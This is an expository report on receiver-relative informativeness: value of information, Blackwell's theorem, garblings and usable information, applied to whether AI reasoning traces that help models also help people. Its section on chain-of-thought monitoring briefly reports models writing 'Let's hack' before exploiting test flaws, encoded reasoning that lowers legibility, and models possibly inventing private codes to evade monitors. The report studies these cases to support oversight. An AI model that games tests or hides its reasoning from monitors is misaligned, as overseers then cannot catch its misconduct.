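# Receiver-relative informativeness, and whether AI explanations that inform models also inform people

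## What does it mean for a message to inform a reader?

Receiver-relative informativeness is the idea that how much a message informs depends on who receives it. Decision theorists and economists judge a message by how much better its reader acts after getting it. Readers differ in what they already know, what they can work out and what they have at stake, so the same words can help one reader a great deal and another not at all. The idea is decades older than modern AI, but it has a new application now that AI models write long accounts of how they reach their answers, which both people and other models read.

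MedCalc-Bench is a set of test problems that each pair a patient's note with a clinical value to calculate. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took one model's step-by-step reasoning on these problems, removed any explicit statement of the answer, and gave the rest to other models. A small model, OpenThinker-7B, got 18% of the problems right without any reasoning text, 24% after writing its own, and 44% when given the reasoning of a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B.

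A person with no medical training might follow every sentence of the same text and still be unable to produce the number. This is a guess, whereas the effect on the model was measured. Pal and colleagues did show explanations to 15 computer science and healthcare researchers, but asked them only for ratings, largely because many of the researchers lacked the expertise to do the calculations. A few definitions help to state exactly what the model gained and the person may not have.

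### From beliefs to payoffs

In this report, a reader is a person or model that receives a message and acts on it, which economists call a "receiver". The sender is whoever chooses or produces the message. The reader does not know the state, the fact that determines which action is best. Here, the state is the correct clinical value. Before any message arrives, the reader has a prior, which assigns a probability p(θ) to each possible state θ.

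A signal is a source of messages whose probabilities depend on the state. To describe one, list the probability of each message m in each state, written p(m | θ). Statisticians call the same object an experiment. A thermometer is a signal in this sense, and a single reading from it is a message. On receiving a message, a reader who follows Bayes' rule replaces the prior with a posterior:

p(θ | m) = p(m | θ) p(θ) / p(m)

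The denominator p(m) is the probability of the message, averaged over the states using the prior. The posterior, averaged over all possible messages, equals the prior. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) gives the intuition that anyone who expects new evidence to shift their belief in a known direction should have shifted it already.

Beliefs alone do not make a message worth anything. For that the reader needs a decision problem: a set of actions a, with a payoff u(a, θ) for each action in each state. The value of information is then the rise in the reader's expected payoff from acting after the message instead of without it:

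V = E[ max E( u(a, θ) | m ) ] − max E( u(a, θ) )

Each "max" means that the reader chooses the action with the highest expected payoff. In the left-hand term, the reader chooses after seeing the message and updating to the posterior, and the outer E averages the resulting payoff over all possible messages. In the right-hand term, the reader chooses using the prior alone. V is never negative for a Bayesian reader, because such a reader can always ignore the message.

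### A message that is right 80% of the time

Suppose two states, A and B, are equally likely. The reader guesses which one holds and earns one point for a correct guess. A signal sends the message "A" or "B", and in either state the message is right 80% of the time. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* uses a signal with the same numbers.

After the message "A", the posterior for A is (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8. By symmetry, the posterior for B after the message "B" is also 0.8. The reader's best guess is therefore the same letter as the message, which earns 0.8 points on average. Without the message, either guess earns 0.5 on average, so the value of information is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points. More generally, as Liang works out, a message with accuracy q above one half is worth q − 1/2 in this problem.

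The same signal has zero value for a reader who already has good reason to be 90% sure of A, because neither message changes that reader's guess. After the message "B", Bayes' rule gives A a posterior of 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69, so A is still the better guess. The message "A" only makes the reader surer. The signal is exactly as accurate as before, and the reader has made no mistake.

Changing the payoffs matters as much. Liang describes a medical test that comes back positive for 95% of people with a condition and 5% of people without it, in a population where 1% have it. A positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 16%. A reader who earns a point for each correct diagnosis should answer "healthy" whatever the result, so the test has no value to that reader. But if the reader loses ten points for a missed case and one for a needless treatment, the reader should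 treat everyone who tests positive, and the test cuts the expected loss from 0.10 points per patient to about 0.055.

Signals therefore can't all be ranked by usefulness. For some pairs, though, one signal is at least as useful as the other to every Bayesian reader in every decision problem. A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s identifies those pairs.

### Three things people call "informative"

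Much of the confusion about whether an explanation is informative arises because "informative" can mean that the explanation correlates with the state of the world, that a particular reader benefits from it, or that a reader feels they have understood.

The standard measure of correlation in this sense is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. It is the average amount by which a message reduces uncertainty about the state. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy, H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ), which is one bit for two equally likely states and zero when the reader is certain. Mutual information is entropy before the message minus expected entropy after it:

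I(θ; M) = H(θ) − H(θ | M)

The 80% message leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty out of one, so it carries 0.28 bits. With a second message that is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first's, the total rises to 0.46 bits. The value to the reader is still 0.3 points. When the messages agree, the reader would have made the same guess after the first one, and when they conflict, the odds are back to even. (Liang sets a version of this with 75% messages as an exercise.) The medical test removes nearly half the uncertainty about who is ill, but it is worth nothing to the reader who earns a point per correct diagnosis.

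Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the message. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, rewrote reasoning texts in several ways, one of which was Base64, an encoding that turns prose into strings of letters and digits. Because the encoding can be reversed exactly, the mutual information between the text and anything else is unchanged. But scores for legibility, or how well a human could follow the text, fell to half the maximum or below for rewrites of this kind. A measure that reflects this loss must depend on what readers can do. One such measure is usable information, which is how much a message helps the best reader within a stated class of limited readers.

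Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train models to raise the mutual information between a reasoning text and the output that follows it, beyond what the prompt already reveals. A model could score well by inventing a private code linking its texts to its outputs. To discourage this, they add a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given text. The need for this penalty seems to me the clearest practical sign that correlation alone is too weak a notion of informing.

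V measures the payoff to a particular reader, and it has an ideal and an actual version. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the framework to AI explanations, using the example of a physician deciding whether to order a biopsy. They compute the expected score of a perfect Bayesian reader who has the available information, which is the most any reader can expect. A biopsy that finds disease scores one point, and skipping the biopsy scores half a point. On one set of hospital data, the perfect reader's expected score was about 0.12 points above that of acting on the prior alone. Measuring what real physicians gain takes an experiment that compares decisions made with and without the explanation. In the 80% example, a person who follows the message half the time and otherwise flips a coin expects 0.65 points, and so gets only half of the available 0.3-point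 gain.

Most questionnaires record whether readers feel they have understood. Pal and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with the statement "After reading, I feel confident I understood the reasoning". In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants rated reasoning texts for qualities including comprehensibility and interpretability. Such ratings are easy to collect, and a reader who feels lost will probably not get much from a text. But a reader can feel sure and be wrong. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a model's answer was correct, the wording of its reasoning steps gave little indication of which steps had affected the answer, so a fluent text may leave its reader confident about the wrong parts.

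### Reasoning texts and the monitors that read them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers or acts. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes such models as ones that "show their working", though, as the title indicates, the working can be incomplete. The faithfulness of a chain of thought is how far it reflects what actually produced the answer.

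Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that in the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a stack of layers and can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has written so far. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to go through the text, which acts as working memory. Training typically rewards only the final answer, not the text that leads to it. So the first reader of a reasoning text is the model that wrote it, and neither the design nor the training requires that a person be able to follow it. In practice people often can, which Korbak and colleagues attribute to the habits of ordinary language that models pick up from human writing.

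Companies and researchers want someone to read a model's reasoning text because it can expose misconduct that is hard to see in the model's actions. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A monitor is a person or model that reads another model's output to look for errors or misconduct. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The 2026 hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, included unsanctioned agent activity. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning texts would probably have caught this activity if the system had been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026).

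A monitor's decision problem is whether to let another model continue, block it or call for review, and the relevant state is whether that model is doing something it should not. For OpenThinker-7B, the state was a clinical value. The same text can therefore greatly help a reader get the answer without helping that reader catch misconduct at all. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things monitoring should detect, and each is a different state to learn about.

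The reader in this work is increasingly a model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that language models commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning text or both. Their pre-release tests of new models also found that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more intelligent.

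Even measurements of what people can follow often rely on model readers. Emmons and colleagues define legibility by whether a human can follow the text, but they used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to assign the scores. They treat monitorability by a human as a lower bound on monitorability in general, which is reasonable if capable models can follow whatever people can. The bound doesn't imply that people can follow whatever models can. OpenThinker-7B's jump from 18% to 44% shows that GPT-OSS-20B's text helped that model, but not how much it would have helped a nurse, a patient or a safety reviewer. When a reasoning text raises a model's payoff, does it also raise a person's, and if only sometimes, what determines when?

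## When is one signal more informative than another for every reader?

If one signal were better than another for every possible reader, an experimenter could test any reader, and a result for a model would also hold for a nurse or a safety reviewer. Blackwell's theorem states exactly when one signal is better for all Bayesian readers, whatever their payoffs. Few pairs of signals meet this condition, and even when a pair does, the ranking can reverse for a reader who has other information.

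### Blackwell's theorem

Suppose a clerk who cannot see the state passes on the messages of the signal that is right 80% of the time, but reverses a quarter of them at random. The clerk's messages are right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The result is a garbling, a signal made by adding noise to another signal without looking at the state again. Throwing away part of a message also counts as adding noise, as in Liang's example of taking two independent readings and forgetting one.

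In symbols, let p(m | θ) be the probability that signal M sends message m in state θ, and let q(n | θ) be the same thing for signal N. N is a garbling of M if some noise rule g(n | m), the probability of turning m into n, satisfies

q(n | θ) = Σ g(n | m) p(m | θ)

in every state, where the sum runs over M's messages. The same g has to work in every state because whoever adds the noise doesn't know the state.

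Under Blackwell's theorem, these three statements are equivalent:

- Every Bayesian reader expects at least as high a payoff with M as with N, in every decision problem.
- N is a garbling of M.
- M's posteriors are a mean-preserving spread of N's. That is, splitting each of N's posteriors into several that average back to it can produce M's posteriors.

When these conditions hold, M ranks above N in the Blackwell order. The clerk's case satisfies all three. With two equally likely states, the 65% signal leaves the reader with a posterior for A of 0.65 or 0.35. If 0.65 is replaced by 0.8 three times out of four and by 0.2 one time out of four, the average is still 0.65. If 0.35 is replaced by 0.2 three times out of four and by 0.8 one time out of four, the average is still 0.35. The resulting posteriors, 0.8 and 0.2, are the ones the 80% signal produces.

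Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing signals across all decision problems from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved that a garbling is never better than the original signal, but proved the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for signals with finitely many messages, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

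The easy direction is that if N is a garbling of M, a reader with M can always match the expected payoff of a reader with N. The reader with M can apply the noise rule to each message and then do whatever the holder of N would do on seeing the result. In every state, the noisy message has the same probabilities as a message from N, so the actions and payoffs do too. Using M directly may give a higher expected payoff.

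The converse is harder. If N is not a garbling of M, some reader must be better off with N. An example adapted from Blackwell's 1951 paper shows how this can happen. There are three equally likely states. A strong signal is "yes" with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3. A weak signal is "yes" with probability 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52, so it is barely better than a coin toss. But it isn't a garbling of the strong signal. The strong signal's probability of "yes" rises by equal steps from state to state, and garbling it would keep the steps equal, but the weak signal's steps are 0.01 and 0.02.

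A reader can now accept or decline a bet that wins 1 point in states 1 and 3 and loses 2 points in state 2. After "yes" from the strong signal, state 3 is twice as likely as state 2, so the bet's expected value is 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0. It is also 0 after "no", so the strong signal doesn't help with this bet. A reader with the weak signal who bets only after "yes" can expect to gain (0.49 − 2 × 0.50 + 0.52) / 3, or about 0.003 points, slightly more than with the strong signal.

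Liang sets out the general proof, which finds such a bet geometrically. A plan lists the probability that a reader takes each action in each state. The plans that a reader can carry out with M form a convex set, because the reader can randomize between any two of them. Suppose each available action is to announce one of N's messages. A reader with N can announce each message as it arrives. If N is not a garbling of M, no reader with M can carry out that plan, so it lies outside the convex set and a flat surface separates it from the set. The coefficients of that surface, used as payoffs, define a decision problem in which a reader does better with N than with M. In the example, the coefficients for betting are 1, −2 and 1.

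A graph helps explain the equivalence with spread-out posteriors. For a fixed action, the expected payoff is a straight line (or flat surface) when plotted against the reader's belief. The reader picks the best action at each belief, so the graph of the best payoff follows the highest of these lines and can only bend upwards. Spreading beliefs around the same average therefore either raises the average payoff or leaves it unchanged. It stays unchanged when all the beliefs lie on the same straight piece, where the reader would take the same action at each belief.

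A Blackwell ranking also holds for readers who disagree about how likely the states are, as long as they all give every state some probability. Bertschinger and Rauh (2013) prove this in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* by treating differences in probability as differences in payoffs. A reader who gives a state double the weight behaves like a reader with the original prior whose payoffs in that state are twice as large. The theorem covers all payoffs, so it covers these readers too.

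### Most pairs have no ranking

The ranking is demanding because it has to hold for every reader. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a pair of signals that can be illustrated with two imaginary medical tests. Suppose half the patients are ill. A strict test is positive for 90% of ill patients and never for healthy ones. A broad test is positive for every ill patient and for 10% of healthy ones.

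If a doctor loses ten points for a missed case and one for a needless treatment, the broad test is much better. A doctor who relies on it treats 5% of all patients needlessly and loses 0.05 points per patient. The strict test misses 5% of all patients, for a loss of 0.5, which is the same as treating everyone without testing. If the two penalties are swapped, the strict test reduces the loss to 0.05 and the broad test is no better than not testing. Both tests provide 0.76 bits of information about who is ill, so a doctor can't choose between them by comparing bits.

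When there are only two states, as here, Blackwell's 1953 paper compares signals by two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. One signal ranks above another if, at every rate of false alarms a reader might tolerate, it allows no more misses. A monitor who wants to know whether a model is misbehaving has a two-state problem, so reasoning texts rank above a log of the model's actions only if they allow no more misses at every rate of false alarms, not just at the one an experimenter chose.

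Bertschinger and Rauh show that with three or more states, one signal can be at least as good as another for every reader choosing between two actions, yet worse for some reader choosing among three. So one text could be more useful than another to a monitor who can only allow or block, but less useful to a monitor who can also call for review.

Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues (2018) observe in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* that most pairs of signals cannot be ranked. Even when a ranking exists, a small change in the probabilities can remove it. If the weak signal's probabilities were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, it would be a garbling of the strong signal, but changing the last probability by 0.01 is enough to make it no longer one.

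I wouldn't make too much of that fragility, because the reader with the strong signal gives up only 0.003 points in a bet with stakes of one and two. The statistician Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure, called deficiency, of how far the best garbling of one signal is from matching another. Banerjee and colleagues prove that when their version of deficiency is small, a reader can lose only a little by having the wrong signal, in any decision problem with bounded stakes. An approximate ranking is often enough in practice. The case of the two medical tests is harder to dismiss, because choosing the wrong one loses ten times as much.

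### More bits can be worth less

Mutual information gives every signal a number, so it can rank any two signals. Adding noise never increases mutual information, so a garbling cannot carry more bits than the original. But a signal can carry far more bits than another and be less useful. Rauh and colleagues construct a case with three states and two signals, X1 and X2, that each take the value "0" or "1".

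| State | Probability | Chance that X1 sends "0" | Chance that X2 sends "0" | Action that earns a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1 | neither |
| 1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 | bet on 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | bet on 2 |

Before any message, the entropy of the state is 1.56 bits. Each signal is "0" half the time. When X1 is "0", states 0 and 1 are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. When X1 is "1", the probabilities of the three states are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, which leaves 1.5 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.25 bits, so X1 carries about 0.31 bits.

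After "0" from X2, the probabilities are 3/4 for state 0 and 1/4 for state 1, leaving 0.811 bits of uncertainty. After "1", states 1 and 2 are equally likely, leaving 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is about 0.91 bits, so X2 carries about 0.66 bits of information, more than twice as many as X1.

But the reader expects to score more with X1. The best plan with X1 is to bet on 1 after "0" and on 2 after "1". Each bet wins half the time, so the reader expects 1/2 a point. With X2, betting on 1 after "0" wins a quarter of the time, and either bet wins half the time after "1", so the reader expects 3/8. A reader with no message can also expect 3/8 by betting on 1 every time. X2 is therefore worth nothing to this reader, and X1 is worth 1/8 of a point.

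Most of the extra information in X2 is about state 0, where neither action brings a reward. The reader needs to tell state 1 from state 2, and X1 is better for that. Neither signal is "0" in state 2, so a "0" rules that state out. In state 1, X1 is "0" two-thirds of the time and X2 only one-third.

Other payoffs reverse the result. Suppose the reader earns a point for correctly saying whether the state is 0. The reader is right 7/8 of the time with X2 but only 5/8 of the time with X1, which is no better than always saying "not 0". Neither signal is a garbling of the other, and the values of 0.66 and 0.31 bits don't show which signal is better for a given reader.

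A longer or more detailed explanation can carry more bits about a model's answer, its method and its mistakes. But a reader who has one decision to make benefits only from the bits relevant to that decision.

### When readers hold other information

So far, the reader has had only a prior and one signal. Real readers also have other information, which can change the ranking of two signals even when that ranking holds for every payoff and every prior.

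Let the state and the key be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1. Signal M is the state XOR the key, so it equals the state when the key is 0 and the opposite bit when the key is 1. Signal N is right about the state 60% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the key. The reader tries to guess the state.

| | Correct guesses with M | Correct guesses with N |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without the key | 50% | 60% |
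| Reader with the key | 100% | 60% |

To a reader without the key, M is as uninformative as a coin toss. M is then a garbling of N, because anyone can reproduce it by ignoring N's message and tossing a coin. N therefore ranks above M in the Blackwell order, and M is not the better signal under any payoffs. For the reader with the key, M reveals the state, so it is at least as good as N in every decision problem. The two readers rank the signals in opposite orders even though both are perfect Bayesians with the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the state.

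Liang notes that a garbling relationship depends on how each signal is related to the state and doesn't determine how the signals are related to each other. It also doesn't determine how they are related to anything else the reader has, such as a key, so this case doesn't contradict any theorem.

Some extra information cannot flip the ranking. Blackwell proved in 1951 that if M ranks above N, then M plus a third signal ranks above N plus that third signal, provided the third signal is independent of both M and N once the state is given. So a second opinion whose errors are unrelated to those of M and N does not change the ranking. The key is useless by itself as evidence about the state, but it does not meet Blackwell's condition, because anyone who knew the state could read the key off M's message.

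Something similar could happen with reasoning texts. Two models with similar training might share abbreviations or habits of phrasing that a person doesn't know, and these would act as a key. The text that helps the model more could then help the person less, even if the model and the person both reason perfectly. The example shows only that this is possible, and experiments would have to measure how often it happens.

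### Rankings that hold whatever else the reader knows

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) characterises when a signal M is at least as valuable as a signal N, whatever the reader's payoffs and other signals. M must satisfy a condition called reveal-or-refine, which requires every message from M to reveal either the state or exactly which message N has sent.

To make "exactly which message" precise, *Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) treats all the randomness in the signals as a single number between 0 and 1. The state and this number together determine which message each signal sends, so each message corresponds to the set of state-and-number pairs that produce it. A message from M refines a message from N if the set for M's message lies entirely inside the set for N's message.

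The condition is sufficient. If a message from M reveals the state, nothing can be more useful. Otherwise it reveals N's message, which the reader can combine with any key or other source just as a holder of N would. The condition is also necessary, because if some message from M reveals neither the state nor N's message, some further information would make N the better signal for some reader.

The clerk's case shows how strict the reveal-or-refine condition is. The 80% message fails it even though the clerk made the 65% message by corrupting the 80% one, because seeing the original neither reveals the state nor tells a reader whether the clerk reversed it. Suppose the reader also has a note recording whether the clerk's version came out right. The note alone gives no clue to the state, but together with the clerk's version it always reveals the state, because the reader keeps the message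 if the note reads "right" and reverses it if the note reads "wrong".

The same note doesn't help a reader who has the original. The original is right 12 times out of 13 when the clerk's version is right, and 4 times out of 7 when the clerk's version is wrong. The reader's best guess is to follow the original in both cases, which gives 80% accuracy, compared with 100% for a reader who has the note and the clerk's corrupted copy.

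Such a note is contrived, and few readers will have one, but the case shows what is required for one signal to be more informative than another for every possible reader. A complete text passes the test against any extract taken from it by a fixed, known rule, because a reader of the whole text can work out what the extract contains. It may fail against a paraphrase that a model writes with some randomness, because a reader of the original can't know which words the model chose.

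Two signals with the same accuracies can also satisfy or fail reveal-or-refine depending on how they were generated. Suppose a reader sees a 65% message and then a further message that moves their posterior to 0.8 or 0.2. That reader is exactly as well informed as a reader of the 80% signal and also knows the 65% message, so reveal-or-refine holds. Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2022) explain in *Information Hierarchies* that any pair with a Blackwell ranking can be constructed this way, with the better signal containing the worse one plus additional information. They also prove that for some larger collections of signals, no construction does this for all the ranked pairs at once.

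A weaker condition is enough when a researcher knows what signals the readers already have. *Comparing experiments in discounted problems* (2024) contrasts such a condition, which holds the reader's earlier signals fixed, with the stronger one from Brooks and colleagues. For a single decision, the weaker condition means using Blackwell's theorem to compare M plus the reader's earlier signals with N plus those same signals. In the example with the key, this gives a clear answer for each reader, and the answers differ. I think this comparison is more useful for AI explanations. No text is likely to be best for readers with every possible kind of prior knowledge, but researchers can at least partly describe what nurses, safety reviewers and particular models each know.

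### Complements and unique information

M and the key are worth nothing separately and half a point per guess together. Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2010), in *When Are Signals Complements or Substitutes?*, use an enemy's encrypted messages and the code for reading them as their leading example of complements. Two signals are complements if having one never lowers the value of the other, in any decision problem:

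V(both) − V(signal 2 alone) ≥ V(signal 1 alone) − V(neither)

Here V is the reader's best expected payoff given the signals in brackets. Two signals are complements if every reader likes a coin toss between getting both and getting neither at least as much as a coin toss between getting one and getting the other. Substitutes satisfy the reverse inequality in every decision problem, as when two advisers work from the same sources and give identical advice.

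A code is an extreme example of a complement because it has no value by itself. A weather forecast and information about the forecaster's accuracy are a less extreme example. Signals can also be complements when each is informative alone. For two states and two messages per signal, Börgers and colleagues prove that this requires "meaning reversal", where two messages that each make a state more likely when received alone make it less likely when received together.

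They illustrate this with Dow and Gorton's story about a technology company. One analyst learns whether the lead engineer is leaving to set up a competitor, and another learns whether the engineer's project is likely to work. A promising project is good news if the engineer stays and bad news if the engineer leaves, so neither analyst can interpret their finding without the other's.

Many pairs are neither complements nor substitutes, including the two independent 80% messages, because the value of the second message depends on the reader's payoffs. It adds nothing for a reader who must guess and earns a point for each correct guess. Another reader earns a point for a correct guess, loses five for a wrong one, and scores zero by declining to guess. With one message, this reader should decline, since guessing would earn an average of 0.8 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.2 points. With two messages, the reader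 can guess only when they agree. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so the reader expects 0.64 − 5 × 0.04 = 0.44 points.

An experiment that gives readers an explanation and records how much they improve therefore measures the value the explanation adds to what those readers already knew. A trial with doctors will make a reasoning text look more valuable than a trial with patients would if medical training and the text are complements, and less valuable if they are substitutes.

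Information theorists have tried to measure such overlaps directly. For two sources Y and Z and a state S, Banerjee and colleagues divide the information into parts:

I(S; Y) = unique to Y + shared

I(S; Y | Z) = unique to Y + complementary

The conditional quantity in the second line is how much Y tells a reader who already has Z. Conditioning on Z removes the information Y shares with Z, which the reader already has, and adds whatever Y and Z reveal only in combination. The one bit that M and the key give about the state is entirely complementary, with no unique or shared part.

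These two equations don't determine the parts until someone defines at least one of the parts. Rauh and colleagues use a definition that considers every way Y and Z could be related to each other while keeping the relationship of each to the state as it is. The unique information in Y is the smallest value of I(S; Y | Z) across these possibilities. Taking the minimum removes as much of the complementary part as the data allow.

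Defined this way, Y's unique information is zero exactly when Y is a garbling of Z. When it is above zero, a reader would do better with Y than with Z in some decision problem. For X1 and X2, computing the minimum gives about 0.20 bits unique to X1, 0.54 unique to X2 and 0.11 shared. X2 has more information, both unique and total, but X1's 0.20 unique bits are enough for its reader to score the extra 1/8 of a point.

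Banerjee and colleagues show that unique information limits how fast two people can generate a secret key. Suppose Alice observes S, Bob observes Y and an eavesdropper observes Z, and Alice sends Bob one public message so that they can agree on a key. The unique information in Y relative to Z is an upper limit on their key rate. If Z is at least as good as Y in the Blackwell order, this limit is zero.

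Unique information is one of several proposals, and computing it requires the full probabilities linking each source to the state. Nobody has those probabilities for a reasoning text and a doctor's training. The concept is still useful for describing what to look for. An explanation can help a particular reader if it contains information that the reader's other sources lack, or if it completes information the reader already has.

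### What the theorem assumes about the reader

Blackwell's theorem covers every payoff and, with the adjustment for priors, almost every starting belief, but it assumes a lot about the readers themselves.

The readers in this comparison are Bayesian. A reader who gives some messages too much weight can do worse with the more informative of two signals than with the other, or worse with a signal than with none.

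These readers also know how the signal works. Bertschinger and Rauh point out that to calculate a posterior, a reader has to know or estimate both the prior and the probability of each message in each state. For a monitor, this would mean knowing how often a model writes a given kind of sentence when it is misbehaving and when it is not. Most people who read a reasoning text have at best a rough idea of these frequencies.

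*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) studies what a reader loses by not knowing where a message came from. It compares a source-aware reader, who sees each message and the process that produced it, with a source-blind reader, who sees only the message. Someone reading individual reviews is source-aware, for example, and someone reading a summary written by a language model is often source-blind.

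Suppose half of all reviewers are always right about a product and the other half toss a coin. A source-blind reader can't tell the two groups apart, so each review has a 75% chance of being right. If a correct guess earns one point and a wrong one loses five, that reader should not guess, and scores zero. A source-aware reader can guess only when the reviewer is reliable, and scores half a point on average. Immorlica and colleagues show that a wider spread of reliability among sources, with the same average, never hurts source-aware readers and makes no difference to source-blind ones.

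More data can make up for some of this. They prove that with two states, two possible messages, and no source that tends to point the wrong way, source-blind readers can catch up by reading more messages, and the number needed depends on how informative the average source is. If some sources are reliably false, catching up may be impossible. When half the sources always give the true answer and half always give the opposite, a source-aware reader learns the state from one message, but a source-blind reader learns nothing from any number of them. This has the same structure as the XOR example, with knowledge of the source as the key.

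Finally, the theorem assumes that readers find the posterior and the best action immediately, however much calculation that takes. It therefore does not distinguish having a text from having worked out everything that follows from it.

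## Why does a message help one reader and not another who has the same facts?

In theory, a reader who already has a model's input gets nothing from an explanation that the model computed from that input. Call the input X and the explanation M. If M depends on the state only through X, it carries no mutual information about the state beyond what X carries:

I(θ; M | X) = 0

Blackwell's theorem gives the same answer. The model produced M from X with no further data about the state, so a perfect Bayesian reader does as well with X alone as with X and M together.

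Real readers do gain from reasoning about facts they already have. OpenThinker-7B had the patient's note with or without GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, but adding the reasoning more than doubled its score on the clinical calculations. Some of that gain may have come from new facts, because the larger model may have known a formula that the smaller one didn't. Arithmetic is a cleaner case because every reader can have all the facts.

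### The factors of 2,021

A reader can find the smaller prime factor of 2,021 using only the rules of arithmetic. The slow way is to divide by each prime in turn. The thirteen primes from 2 to 41 all leave remainders, and then 43 goes in exactly 47 times. The message "43" adds nothing for a reader who can do this instantly, but it saves a slower reader thirteen failed divisions and takes only one division to check.

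Another reader might notice that 2,021 is 45² − 2², or (45 − 2)(45 + 2), and get 43 × 47 without searching for factors. That reader doesn't need the message either, and may be no faster at division than the reader who needs it.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) measure information relative to what a reader can do with it. The reader assigns a probability to each possible state, and the reader's loss is −log₂ of the probability assigned to the true one. The loss is one bit if that probability is 1/2 and three bits if it is 1/8.

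The reader must choose a predictor f from a class 𝒱 of allowed ones. (This 𝒱 is unrelated to the V that stood for the value of information.) A predictor turns a message m, or no message, written ∅, into probabilities for the states. The lowest average costs that the class allows, without and with the message, are

H_𝒱(θ) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[ −log₂ f[∅](θ) ]

H_𝒱(θ | M) = min over f in 𝒱 of E[ −log₂ f[m](θ) ]

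and the usable information, which Xu and colleagues call V-information, is the difference:

I_𝒱(M → θ) = H_𝒱(θ) − H_𝒱(θ | M)

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, usable information is Shannon's mutual information. If 𝒱 contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of noise, it is the variance that a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues also require "optional ignorance", meaning that a reader can always ignore the message and make the same forecast whatever it says. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, but people can't always ignore what they have read.

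For a reader who already has X, the usable information in M is the further fall in cost:

I_𝒱(M → θ | X) = H_𝒱(θ | X) − H_𝒱(θ | X, M)

Applying this to factoring requires many numbers, because if 2,021 were the only one, a predictor that always answered "43" would be perfect without using any input. So suppose the smaller factor is equally likely to be any of the eight primes from 17 to 43, and the larger factor is some bigger prime. The reader sees the product and can test a limited number of the eight primes as divisors, but can't use the product in any other way. The message names the smaller factor.

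| Divisions allowed | Usable bits in the product alone | Usable bits the message adds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 |

With four divisions, the reader finds the factor half the time. Otherwise, four candidates remain, which is two bits of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is therefore one bit, which the message removes. Seven divisions always identify the factor, by elimination if necessary. In every row, Shannon's measure assigns three bits to the product and none to the message.

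Adding predictors to a class never raises the reader's loss, with or without the message. But the difference between the two losses, which is how much the message helps, can grow or shrink. In the table, the more capable readers gain less from the message, though a reader who couldn't read numerals would gain nothing.

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, find a similar pattern when they compare neural networks' encodings of the same inputs. Two encodings can look different to a restricted reader and identical to a more capable one.

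### How computation creates usable information

The data processing inequality in information theory states that no computation on a message can increase its mutual information with anything else. Computation can, however, increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption scheme whose public key includes the product of two large primes. Anyone who could factor that product could decrypt the message, so the encrypted text is as informative as the original to a reader with unlimited computing power. It contains almost no usable information for a reader who only understands ordinary language. Encryption removes the usable information for this second reader and decryption restores it, while the mutual information stays the same.

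In the earlier XOR example, the reader lacked the key, and no amount of calculation would have helped. By contrast, someone with an RSA message and the public key has all the facts needed to decrypt it and lacks only the time to do the computation. When a model explains something it worked out from an input the reader also has, it has already done some of the reader's computation.

Usable information also depends on direction, unlike mutual information. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers efficiently recover them from the product. The primes therefore contain more usable information about the product than the product does about the primes.

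### Payoffs, and the gap between two classes of reader

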